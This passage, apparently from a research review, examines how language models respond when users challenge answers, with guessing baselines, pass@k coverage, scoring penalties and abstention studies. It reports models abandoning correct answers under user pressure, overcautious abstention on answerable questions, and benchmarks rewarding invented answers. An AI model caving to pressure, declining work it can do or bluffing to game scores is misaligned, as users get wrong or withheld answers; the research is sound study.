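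These steering tests left the model no room to reason, which may be why the two rates fell together. To check for a shared cause, Lee trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell which wrong answers the model would correct. Lee then used it to predict which right answers the model would give up. With short replies, the predictions were better than chance and improved on those from the model's confidence alone. With long replies, they added nothing. Lee recorded the internal states before the reply began, so the reply limit couldn't have affected them. The difference must therefore come from what the model wrote. A model seems to have one general tendency to switch when it answers at once, but to switch according to its reasoning when it has room to reason. Lee didn't steer the Qwen models with long replies, so steering might still reduce caving without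 also reducing corrections in that setting.

A reliable direction may also be hard to find. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found a direction that seemed to predict caving, but it did little better than chance on questions they had not used to find it.

Ideally, an evaluator would steer a model towards keeping its answer only when that answer is right. Qwen3-4B gained 6.9 points when Lee used the answer key to decide when to do this, but at most 0.4 points when a classifier had to estimate which answers were right.

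### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) already centered on the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported large gains from asking models to review their own work. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. This fixes the cave rate at zero, so any correction raises accuracy.

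Reviewing answers raised accuracy with the answer key but lowered it without the key. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% without it. On school mathematics, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 91.5% without it. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Their results also depended on the review prompt. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on the same mathematics when told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify and explain its answer.

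They raised two further objections that still apply. One is that in some studies, the first prompt left out instructions that the follow-up supplied. The other is that a model that answers several times should do better even without being challenged. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine replies, while a majority vote over nine separate replies reached 88.2%. A fair test would therefore compare pressing with a control that has the same instructions and the same amount of computation but no challenge.

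Lee's experiment has no run in which Qwen3-4B reasoned at length without being challenged. The model gave its first answers without reasoning and reasoned only after the challenge, so the 43% correction rate may measure the benefit of reasoning, with the user's doubt adding little or nothing. Lee suggests that a bare challenge acts as feedback when a model has room to reason, but the data can't separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of the reasoning.

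A large gain in Zhang's study may have a similar cause. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 17% to 43% after it revised its answers. But *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports 40% accuracy for the same model on much harder problems, so 17% probably understates what it could do at the first attempt.

In an experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, a small Qwen model reasoned both before and after a prompt beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. Their counts imply that the model corrected 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones. It gained accuracy only because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that started above 51% would have lost accuracy. On cryptic crosswords, the same prompt corrected 7% of wrong answers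 and spoiled 62% of right ones. Some answers would have changed without the prompt, because the model sampled most of its replies at random.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that newer models do gain from reviewing their answers on some tasks. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for a combination of true and false values satisfying a formula, which is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 76% to 94% without spoiling any correct answers. On a broader reasoning test, models gained more on the parts where answers were easier to check, and little or nothing on tasks such as recommending films.

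On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. The model changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected a larger number of wrong answers. This looks more like answering afresh than finding mistakes.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering, now do much of their correcting in the first reply. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21% to 55% of these models' replies, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. A visible change of mind does not necessarily help. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a stricter definition, counting only switches to a different strategy, and found them in about 6% of replies. In mathematics, those replies were right less often than the others, even among replies to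 the same problem.

The added reasoning can still have a very large total effect. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98% of a set of hard puzzles at the first attempt with maximum reasoning, up from 24%, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of them, up from 70%. At that setting, neither model adopted an answer that the user pushed in any of 1,196 conversations. These results supersede Huang and colleagues' conclusion for problems that a model can check as it works. They also mean that pressing has almost no wrong answers left to correct. The result doesn't extend to every kind of question. When Jittham's trials asked whether hotel reviews were genuine, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still gave up right verdicts in 18% of them.

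### Why open trivia questions recover so rarely

Lee's correction rate of 43% is far above the 15% Tran found with bare contradiction in open trivia. Across four challenges, Aamir and Bin Adil's two small models corrected about 13% of their wrong trivia answers and replaced about 42% of their right ones with wrong ones.

The wording of the challenge is unlikely to explain Lee's high correction rate. One of Aamir and Bin Adil's four challenges was identical to Lee's. Zhang tested five revision instructions on the same first answers from 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The more forceful instructions increased spoiled answers more than corrections. Wording does affect caving, but the effect varies by model. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, "Are you sure?" did more damage to the Qwen model than an emotional appeal did, but less to the Llama model. Still, no wording has come close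 to Lee's correction rate in open trivia.

Answer options should make correction easier. A model that drops one of four options has three left, while a model that drops a painter's name has to produce another. Yet options alone don't seem to be enough. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, challenged models on four-option questions and demanded a concise reply. Qwen2.5-3B corrected 12% of its errors and a version of Qwen3-4B corrected 14%, close to the 12% that Lee found with the 96-token limit. (How many corrections guessing among the remaining options would produce is a separate problem, and it affects the 43% too.)

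Of the explanations, reply length has been tested most directly, because Lee changed only the length limit and kept the questions fixed. But those questions were all multiple choice, and neither trivia experiment compared short and long replies to a bare challenge. The benefit of having room to reason may therefore not extend to open questions.

The evidence for a difference between reasoning and recall is only indirect. The contrast between mathematics and crosswords suggests one, as does the link that Stav and colleagues found between gains and checkable answers. *Medal Matters* (Choi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested pure recall by asking 12 models about Olympic medal tables and then replying "Really?" Accuracy fell in most cases, but the prompt told the models to begin with "Yes" or "No", which left them little room to reconsider. MMLU mixes calculation with recall, and Lee reports only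 one correction rate for all its subjects.

Longer replies probably help mainly when the task requires reasoning. Tran's re-asks corrected only 7% of wrong answers in school mathematics when the replies had to be short, so a reasoning task without room to reason isn't enough either. A better test would ask a model the same trivia questions with and without answer options, and with short and long replies. If long replies also raised the correction rate without options, late recall would more plausibly explain the corrections. If they helped only with options, the model would more likely be ruling out wrong choices.

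## How often would repeated guessing be right without knowledge?

On a question with four options, a responder who knows nothing has a 25% chance of picking the right one. If the questioner says "wrong" after each miss and the responder never repeats an option, the chance of finding the answer rises to 50% after two tries, 75% after three and 100% after four. The responder has a ¾ chance of needing a second try and then a ⅓ chance of picking correctly from the remaining options, so the second try adds ¾ × ⅓ = ¼. Each later try also adds ¼. With N options, each try adds 1/N, so the chance of finding the answer within k tries is k/N.

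A responder that couldn't rule out its earlier picks would do worse. Its chance of being right at least once in k tries is 1 − (¾)ᵏ, or 44% after two tries, 58% after three and 68% after four. A model is in this position when it makes each guess in a new chat. Within a single chat, its input includes its earlier answers, so it can avoid repeating them.

These percentages are guessing baselines, meaning the accuracy that a responder without the relevant knowledge would reach under the same procedure. Since extra tries raise the baseline, a right answer on the third try is much weaker evidence of knowledge than one on the first.

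Extra tries can inflate a test score considerably. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, and an evaluator gives it two more tries at the other 40%. If the model guesses blindly among the three options it hasn't tried, without repeating a guess, it will get two thirds of those questions right on average. That adds 26.7 points and brings the score to 86.7%.

Huang and colleagues used this arithmetic to check the gains that older models made when they were asked to revise only the answers that were wrong according to the answer key. On five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% after two rounds of revision, but random picks from the remaining options would have reached 87.9%. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, while random picks would have taken it to 91.0%, presumably because it kept many of its wrong answers. Two more rounds of random picks would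 have given both models a perfect score.

### How the questioner gives the answer away

A responder that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. Suppose it always switches to another random option when pressed. If the questioner presses only the wrong answers, accuracy rises to 50% after one round. If the questioner presses every answer, the responder abandons all its right answers and corrects a third of its wrong ones, so accuracy stays at ¾ × ⅓ = 25%. The follow-up could have the same wording in both cases. The gain comes entirely from the questioner's choice of which answers to press, which depends on knowing the key.

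A user who keeps asking "Are you sure?" until the right name appears, and then stops, reveals the correct answer in the same way, because the user decides which answer counts as final by not asking again.

The best-known case of this leak is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the problems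 knowing the answers.

Pfungst eventually found the signal. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. When large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner, Hans was right in only 6% of trials. He didn't need to know any of the answers, because he tapped through the numbers in turn and the questioner's movement showed him where to stop. A model that names one candidate after another gets the same help from a user who stops it at the right one.

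Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that a person who knows the answer shouldn't both ask the question and score the response. He wrote the article because researchers were still neglecting this in experiments with animals. A computer makes no head movements, but it still gives away whether an answer was right if it checks the answer key before deciding whether to challenge the response. Lee avoided the problem by sending the same challenge after every answer, right or wrong.

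### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose that a responder knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, and that its guesses succeed with probability g, the guessing baseline. Its observed accuracy P is then:

P = K + (1 − K)g

Subtracting g from both sides gives P − g = K(1 − g), and so:

K = (P − g) / (1 − g)

A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly on the first try has K = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 46.7%. After two more tries at the questions it missed, P rises to 86.7% and g rises to 75%, so K is (0.867 − 0.75)/0.25, which is still 46.7%. The correction removes all the inflation as long as g matches the number of tries. An evaluator who allowed three tries but still used 25% for g would credit the model with knowing 82% of the answers.

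Examiners have long applied the same correction as a penalty. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching module for educational testers, explains the method. The examiner subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. The fraction is 1/(N − 1), which assumes even guessing among N options. On four-option questions, 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones give a score of 60 − 40/3, or 46.7. Examinees are told to leave a question blank if they would be guessing among all the options, but to guess if they are merely unsure.

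Recent AI benchmarks also use the correction, often question by question. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong one loses a third of a point on a four-option question and a full point on a two-option question. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, an item can have several parts, and g is the product of the chances of guessing each part correctly. An item with a yes-or-no part and a four-option part has a baseline of ½ × ¼, or 12.5%.

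It is easy to get g wrong, so it helps to measure it. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test on industrial machines, also scored a baseline that used no language model. After the correction, the baseline should have scored about zero. It came close on one level of the test but scored 6.2% on another, where a question template accepted answers within too wide a margin.

### When guesses are not even

The usual value of g, one divided by the number of options, assumes that a responder who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of them. The Educational Testing Service review *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists several reasons to doubt this, including partial knowledge, a habit of choosing certain positions, and the ability to rule out some options. *Using Distractors in Correcting for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* (Dodeen, 2005) proposes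 a formula that accounts for how strongly each wrong option, or distractor, attracts examinees.

Plausible distractors can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose two of the four options are obviously wrong, and a responder picks at random between the other two. It gets 50% right, and the standard formula estimates that it knows a third of the answers, although it can't tell the right answer from the plausible distractor on any question. If the questioner then presses it only on its wrong answers, it switches to the one plausible option left and reaches 100% after two tries. Suppose instead that one distractor is so tempting that everyone without the knowledge picks it. They all score zero at first, and the formula gives −33%. Pressing them would then raise their score even if they chose at random among the other three options.

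In answer-until-correct scoring, a format used in educational testing, examinees keep choosing until they find the right option, and they earn fewer points the more tries they need. If a right answer on a four-option question earns 3 points on the first try, 2 on the second, 1 on the third and 0 on the fourth, a blind guesser averages 1.5 points, and someone who can always rule out two options averages 2.5. The format therefore gives credit for partial knowledge, whereas a single try is scored only as right or wrong. Frary (1980) found in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* that partial information leads to substantially different expected scores under different scoring methods. An evaluator who presses a model repeatedly can likewise record which try produced the right answer. Blind elimination would spread the successes evenly over the four tries, so a cluster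 on the second try would suggest that the model had narrowed the options down.

### Does Lee's result beat chance?

With long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its roughly 340 wrong answers on MMLU. If it had always switched at random to one of the three remaining options, it would have corrected about 33%, or 113 answers instead of 147. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments, so random switching doesn't explain the result.

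The 33% baseline is also high, because it assumes that the model changed every wrong answer. Qwen3-4B kept 86% of its right answers, so it didn't switch every time. If it had changed wrong answers as often as right ones, 13.6% of the time, and chosen the replacements at random, it would have corrected a third of that share, or 4.5% of its wrong answers. The appropriate baseline depends on how many wrong answers the model replaced with other wrong ones, which Lee doesn't report.

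For the same reason, a correction rate below 33% doesn't show that a model was guessing. With short replies, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its errors, but it would have corrected just 2.8% if it had switched answers at random, as often as it changed right answers to wrong ones.

OLMo-2's results are harder to interpret because models that know very different things could have the same correction rate. With long replies, OLMo-2 corrected 33.7% of its roughly 205 wrong MMLU answers, almost exactly the rate for random switching, and changed 19.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that spotted all its errors but chose replacements at random would correct a third of them. So would a model that changed only half of its wrong answers and picked the right replacement two times in three.

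Uneven guessing makes even the Qwen result harder to interpret. If a model could correctly rule out one of the three remaining options after each wrong answer, and picked at random between the other two, it would correct 50% of its errors. Lee's 43.2% rules out blind elimination, but informed elimination could explain it without the model having to recall the answer. Qwen3-4B had up to 1,024 tokens in which to rule options out.

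### Common answers to open questions

*AusClinBench* sets the guessing baseline at zero for any part that asks for a number or free text rather than a choice between options. That is usually about right for a single guess, but it can be far too low for repeated guesses.

Researchers measure coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, that is 63% after 100 tries and practically 100% after 1,000. The tries are usually separate, so the model isn't told that an earlier answer was wrong. But the scorer uses an answer key to pick out the right answer, much as a user does by stopping when the right answer appears.

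Some people have cited high coverage as evidence that small models have hidden abilities. In a 2024 study, Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a very small open model, on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems with short answers. The model solved 0.27% of the problems on one try and 57% at least once in 10,000 tries.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested how many correct answers repeated guessing could explain. They listed the most common answers in the MATH training set and used the same list as guesses for every problem, without reading the problems. The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10. The first 1,000 guesses included the right answer for 73% of the 128 problems they tested. All eight Pythia models, including one with 12 billion weights, did worse than the list. Counting up from 1 did about as well as the list for roughly the first 100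 guesses.

Pfungst had met the same problem with Hans, who tended to tap three times whatever the question. Pfungst therefore gave little weight to Hans's success when the right answer was three.

Yona and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind ten right answers from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and found it wrong in nine. One problem asked how far a cyclist had ridden before meeting a friend. The model multiplied 2 by 5 to get 10, set 10 equal to 4x, wrongly concluded that x was 5, and gave the correct answer of 5 miles. Ten answers are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the comparison against the list. Stronger models can reach right answers through valid reasoning more often. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 right answers that Llama-3-8B gave to easier school mathematics problems, and more than 90% had valid reasoning.

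The larger Llama-3-70B clearly beat the list, with 97% coverage after 1,000 samples. When Yona and colleagues kept only 10 of its samples and filled the other 990 places from the list, coverage was still 91%. The figures only partly support their conclusion that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. Most of the model's advantage came from its first few samples, but using its own samples for the other 990 places cut the share of unsolved problems from 9% to 3%. That is a large reduction, although it amounts to only about eight problems.

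Yona and colleagues express coverage relative to the list by applying the correction for guessing, with the list's coverage as g. For Llama-3-70B, that gives (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 89%. The list draws on knowledge of which answers are common, so this is not strictly a correction for complete ignorance. The list also has no repeats, whereas a model's 1,000 samples contain many duplicates.

Their test of factual recall is closer to what happens when a user presses a model for a name. They asked four Gemini and Gemma models 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions about people, places and works. With enough guesses, the list of common answers beat repeated sampling from all four models, but the result depended on the type of question. The training data contained only 52 different answers for a sports player's position, so a list soon covers them. It contained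 9,608 for the names of somebody's children, and the model did better than the list on those questions. A correct answer after many guesses is therefore much stronger evidence of recall for a child's name than for a playing position, where it is weak evidence.

A question can have a short list of possible answers even without training data. Yona and colleagues mention the question of which land mammal has the longest tail. Someone who didn't know the answer could go through the known land mammals and would eventually reach the giraffe.

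### Newer work on coverage

The models in these tests, Pythia (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models because it depends on the number of tries and the range of possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 100% coverage on a set of probability problems after 8,192 tries. The problems had only 30 different answers among them. Guessing at random from 30 values gives about a 97% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 100 tries.

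Researchers also use coverage to debate whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, gives it new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen model before and after this training, with 1,024 samples per problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Coverage fell from 27 of 30 to 25 on the 2024 problems and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 problems. Four problems account for these changes, and on three of them the model that solved the problem was right only one to three times in 1,024.

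Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. One right answer in 1,024 is about what blind guessing would produce. Only the result on the fourth problem, which the trained model got right 24 times and the original model never did, is well above that. Some researchers therefore limit the number of tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because with more tries, flawed reasoning can lead to right answers by chance.

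Dragoi and colleagues propose keeping the large number of samples but requiring reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the samples are right. They illustrate it with two imaginary models that both average 50%. One is right half the time on every problem, and the other is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. At τ = 0.8, the first scores zero and the second scores 50%. On five kinds of mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its samples, but only 1% in at least four fifths. The best version trained with reinforcement learning solved 34% and 23% at the same two thresholds.

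Requiring a model to answer correctly and reliably rules out luck in sampling, since guessing uniformly among 30 values succeeds only about 3% of the time. It doesn't rule out every kind of luck, because a model that always answered "2" would be perfectly reliable on problems whose answer is 2.

Repeating multiple-choice questions has the same limitation, because a model that knew nothing and always chose option C would be right ten times out of ten on about a quarter of four-option questions. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options would be right ten times out of ten about once in ten million attempts, but this assumes that each guess is independent, which isn't true of a model with a fixed preference. The researchers asked models each question ten times and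 counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of four-option questions, but only 73% of those consistent answers were right. It kept giving the same wrong answer on 22% of all the questions.

All these measures require a scorer who has the answer key. An ordinary user has no key and must judge each answer by how plausible it looks, so will sometimes accept a wrong one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* analyses this problem for computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass imperfect tests. More tries don't make the tests better at catching faulty programs, so accuracy has a ceiling, and the best number of tries is often below ten.

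The same reasoning applies to a user who presses until an answer seems right. Suppose each try is right 20% of the time, and the user accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), or 71%, chance of being right, whether it is the first answer or the fiftieth. Pressing longer makes the user more likely to get an answer they accept, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

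## What does an instruction to guess reveal after "I don't know"?

In the response-threshold model, a responder declines to answer when its confidence in its best answer is below a threshold t. An instruction to guess makes it give that answer anyway.

How often a model's withheld answers are right depends on how confident it must be before it answers, as well as on what it knows. Suppose two models know exactly the same things. On a test of 100 questions, each is 90% confident of its answer to 40 questions, 50% confident on 30 and 10% confident on the other 30, and its answers are right at exactly those rates. One model answers whenever its confidence is above 30%, and the other only when its confidence is above 70%.

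| | Bold model (t = 30%) | Cautious model (t = 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 51 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 19 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 60 |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 51 | 36 |
| Score if each wrong answer loses 3 points | −6 | 24 |
| Right when told to guess the rest | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Right in total after guessing | 54 | 54 |

The difference in threshold makes the bold model appear to know more on an ordinary test. It also makes the cautious model appear to have withheld more when an evaluator tells both models to guess, because 30% of its forced answers are right. The models decline different questions, so to compare their knowledge, an evaluator should make them answer every question and compare their total numbers of correct answers.

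### Penalties for wrong answers

A scoring rule can make a particular threshold the best one. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A responder with confidence p can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. This is above zero when:

p > c / (1 + c)

To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the examiner sets t = c/(1 + c), which gives:

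c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The usual correction for guessing on four-option questions deducts a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. With that deduction, a blind guess neither gains nor loses points on average.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks score models this way and so reward them for making things up. They imagine Model A, which indicates when it is unsure and never invents an answer, and Model B, which is the same except that it guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher, so tuning models to do well on these tests encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because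 they doubt that a few extra tests for invented answers would outweigh all the others.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a model with a very low threshold for answering. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. An instruction to guess would have changed little, because the model was already guessing.

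Training a model with penalties for wrong answers doesn't necessarily produce the intended confidence threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three small models with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. By the same reasoning as above, the models should have answered when their confidence was above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. But the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the TriviaQA questions.

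Zhang and colleagues propose moving the decision about whether to answer outside the model. They train the model only to answer accurately, and a separate program estimates the confidence of each answer and withholds those below a threshold. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model. With a probe estimating confidence, this system's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. The system also gives an evaluator an answer to every question, including those it would normally decline, so the evaluator doesn't need to tell the model to guess.

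### Does low confidence cause abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models follow something like a threshold. They first made GPT-4o choose among four options on 1,000 factual questions and recorded its confidence in each choice, based on the probability it gave that option. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

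GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Around that point, a ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points, so GPT-4o could answer one question and decline another when it was equally confident in both.

GPT-4o was very cautious. If it did equally well in both rounds on the questions it chose to answer, it got about 337 of the 566 declined questions (60%) right when it had to choose, compared with 69% of those it chose to answer. The prompt probably explains much of this caution, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The 60% is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because some options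 were easy to rule out. For example, a question about who received a scientific award in 2010 offered "Golden Gate" as one of the four choices.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues applied activation steering to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They steered it using the difference between its average internal states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of new questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that about half of the additional answers were right.

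The experiment is somewhat circular. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probabilities the model gave to its best option and to abstaining. Adding this difference may therefore make the model more willing to answer without making it more confident of the answer. They attribute about a quarter of the effect to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Still, confidence and abstention were closely linked in all four models they analysed, so the threshold model seems roughly right.

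The researchers also told the models what threshold to use. GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it remained too cautious. With a stated threshold of about 46%, it still abstained half the time when it was 80% confident. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. An instruction to guess may likewise lower a model's threshold without bringing it to zero.

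### An extra option that produces abstention

Ling and colleagues argue that some abstention has little to do with uncertainty. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they gave three models a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, to 59.5%. The models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, even though every question had a definite answer. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two tests. On four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

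Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's response described its use of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label means. But they still asked the models whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so the models could easily infer what the third label stood for.

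In these tests, "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and both tests include questions for which that is the right answer. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of those, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately. Choosing it when the facts do settle the matter looks more like a logical mistake than an admission of ignorance. When the researchers asked why, the models attributed the choice to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise an ability the models had, but the models were only restating their answer.

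The researchers then pressed the models in the same chat, telling them that the declined questions could be reasoned out and that they had to choose true or false. They got 66.1% right. Blind guessing would get 50%, so the correction for guessing gives:

K = (0.661 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 32%

By this estimate, the models could work out about a third of the answers they had declined to give, and guessed the rest. The share they could work out ranged from 5% to 67% across models and tests.

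Even 32% may overstate how much the extra option suppressed. If the option had no effect on the questions the models still answered, the whole 19.8-point loss came from the 34.5% they declined. In that case, they got about 57% of those right when they first answered without the option, which is only about 15% after correction for guessing. The second chance to reason, or the encouragement in the follow-up, may explain the gap between 15% and 32%.

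New reasoning is a likely explanation because a model can't answer these questions from memory. One of the tests uses nonsense facts, such as that an eccentric "waxes animalism", which a model has to combine to reach the answer. In one example, GPT-5.4-nano proved a conclusion when it could choose only true or false, chose "Unknown" when that was available, and proved the conclusion again after the follow-up, using a different chain of facts.

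A model forced to answer can also be right without finding a proof. In another example, the facts implied that Jack was human, and that he was either a human or a phone, so the claim that he was an iPhone was false. GPT-5.4-nano found only that the facts didn't prove Jack was an iPhone, and chose the uncertain option. When it had to pick true or false, it correctly chose false, but a model that chooses "false" whenever it can't find a proof would give the same answer.

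Ling and colleagues looked for right answers in the reasoning the models wrote before abstaining. A program classified this reasoning as pointing to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite one in 37.4%, a difference that could be chance. They report that the models ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not apply to the models people use. In Google's Gemma family, training to follow instructions increased abstention in the two smaller models but had little effect in the two larger ones.

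### Forced answers to factual questions

Models are right far less often on open factual questions they first declined than on those they chose to answer. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained models to answer questions from documents found by a search, and to reply "unknown" if the documents weren't enough. They then removed the "unknown" option. On the questions it had declined, Qwen3-8B was right 10.9% of the time on average across seven question sets, compared with 53.8% on those it had chosen to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.9% and 47.7%.

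The gap between 10.9% and the 66.1% in the logic tests is partly due to the format, because blind guesses succeed far more often on true-or-false questions. After correction for guessing, the figures are roughly 11% and 32%. Park and colleagues also counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer, which misses some correct answers that are worded differently. And because the models had learned to abstain when the documents were inadequate, their abstentions are better evidence that the search failed than that the weights lack the fact.

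Zhang and colleagues' models had no documents to consult, so their results are better evidence about stored facts. Of the questions that the models declined after TruthRL training, they had answered an average of 84.3% wrongly before it, and therefore about 16% correctly. Those earlier answers don't show exactly what the trained models would have said if forced to answer.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, forced answers without sending the model another message. Their prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model was about to say "unsure", their program discarded that token and other uninformative ones, chose the most likely remaining token and let the model continue from there. This is close to removing "I don't know" as an option in the Gadsden example. It also avoids the main weakness of an instruction to guess, which is that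 its wording can affect the answer.

The gains varied widely by model. On questions about the most common subjects in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B's rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. Mistral therefore seemed to know more than LLaMA3-70B before the change but less after it. The scores in the table at the start of this section depend on the threshold in a similar way. The smaller LLaMA3-8B gained 3.8 points. More than half of its original replies had been "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, so the method recovered a right answer from fewer than 8% of them. These models are old, and newer ones may have different thresholds.

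Tao and colleagues make a much larger claim from a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the model's k most likely tokens. They report that LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2% when they counted only the most likely token and 57.9% with the top five. But they counted a hit whenever a token shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "ing" would count as a hit for "Washington". The experiment that blocked "unsure" is better evidence because the model had to produce the whole answer.

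### One forced answer and many

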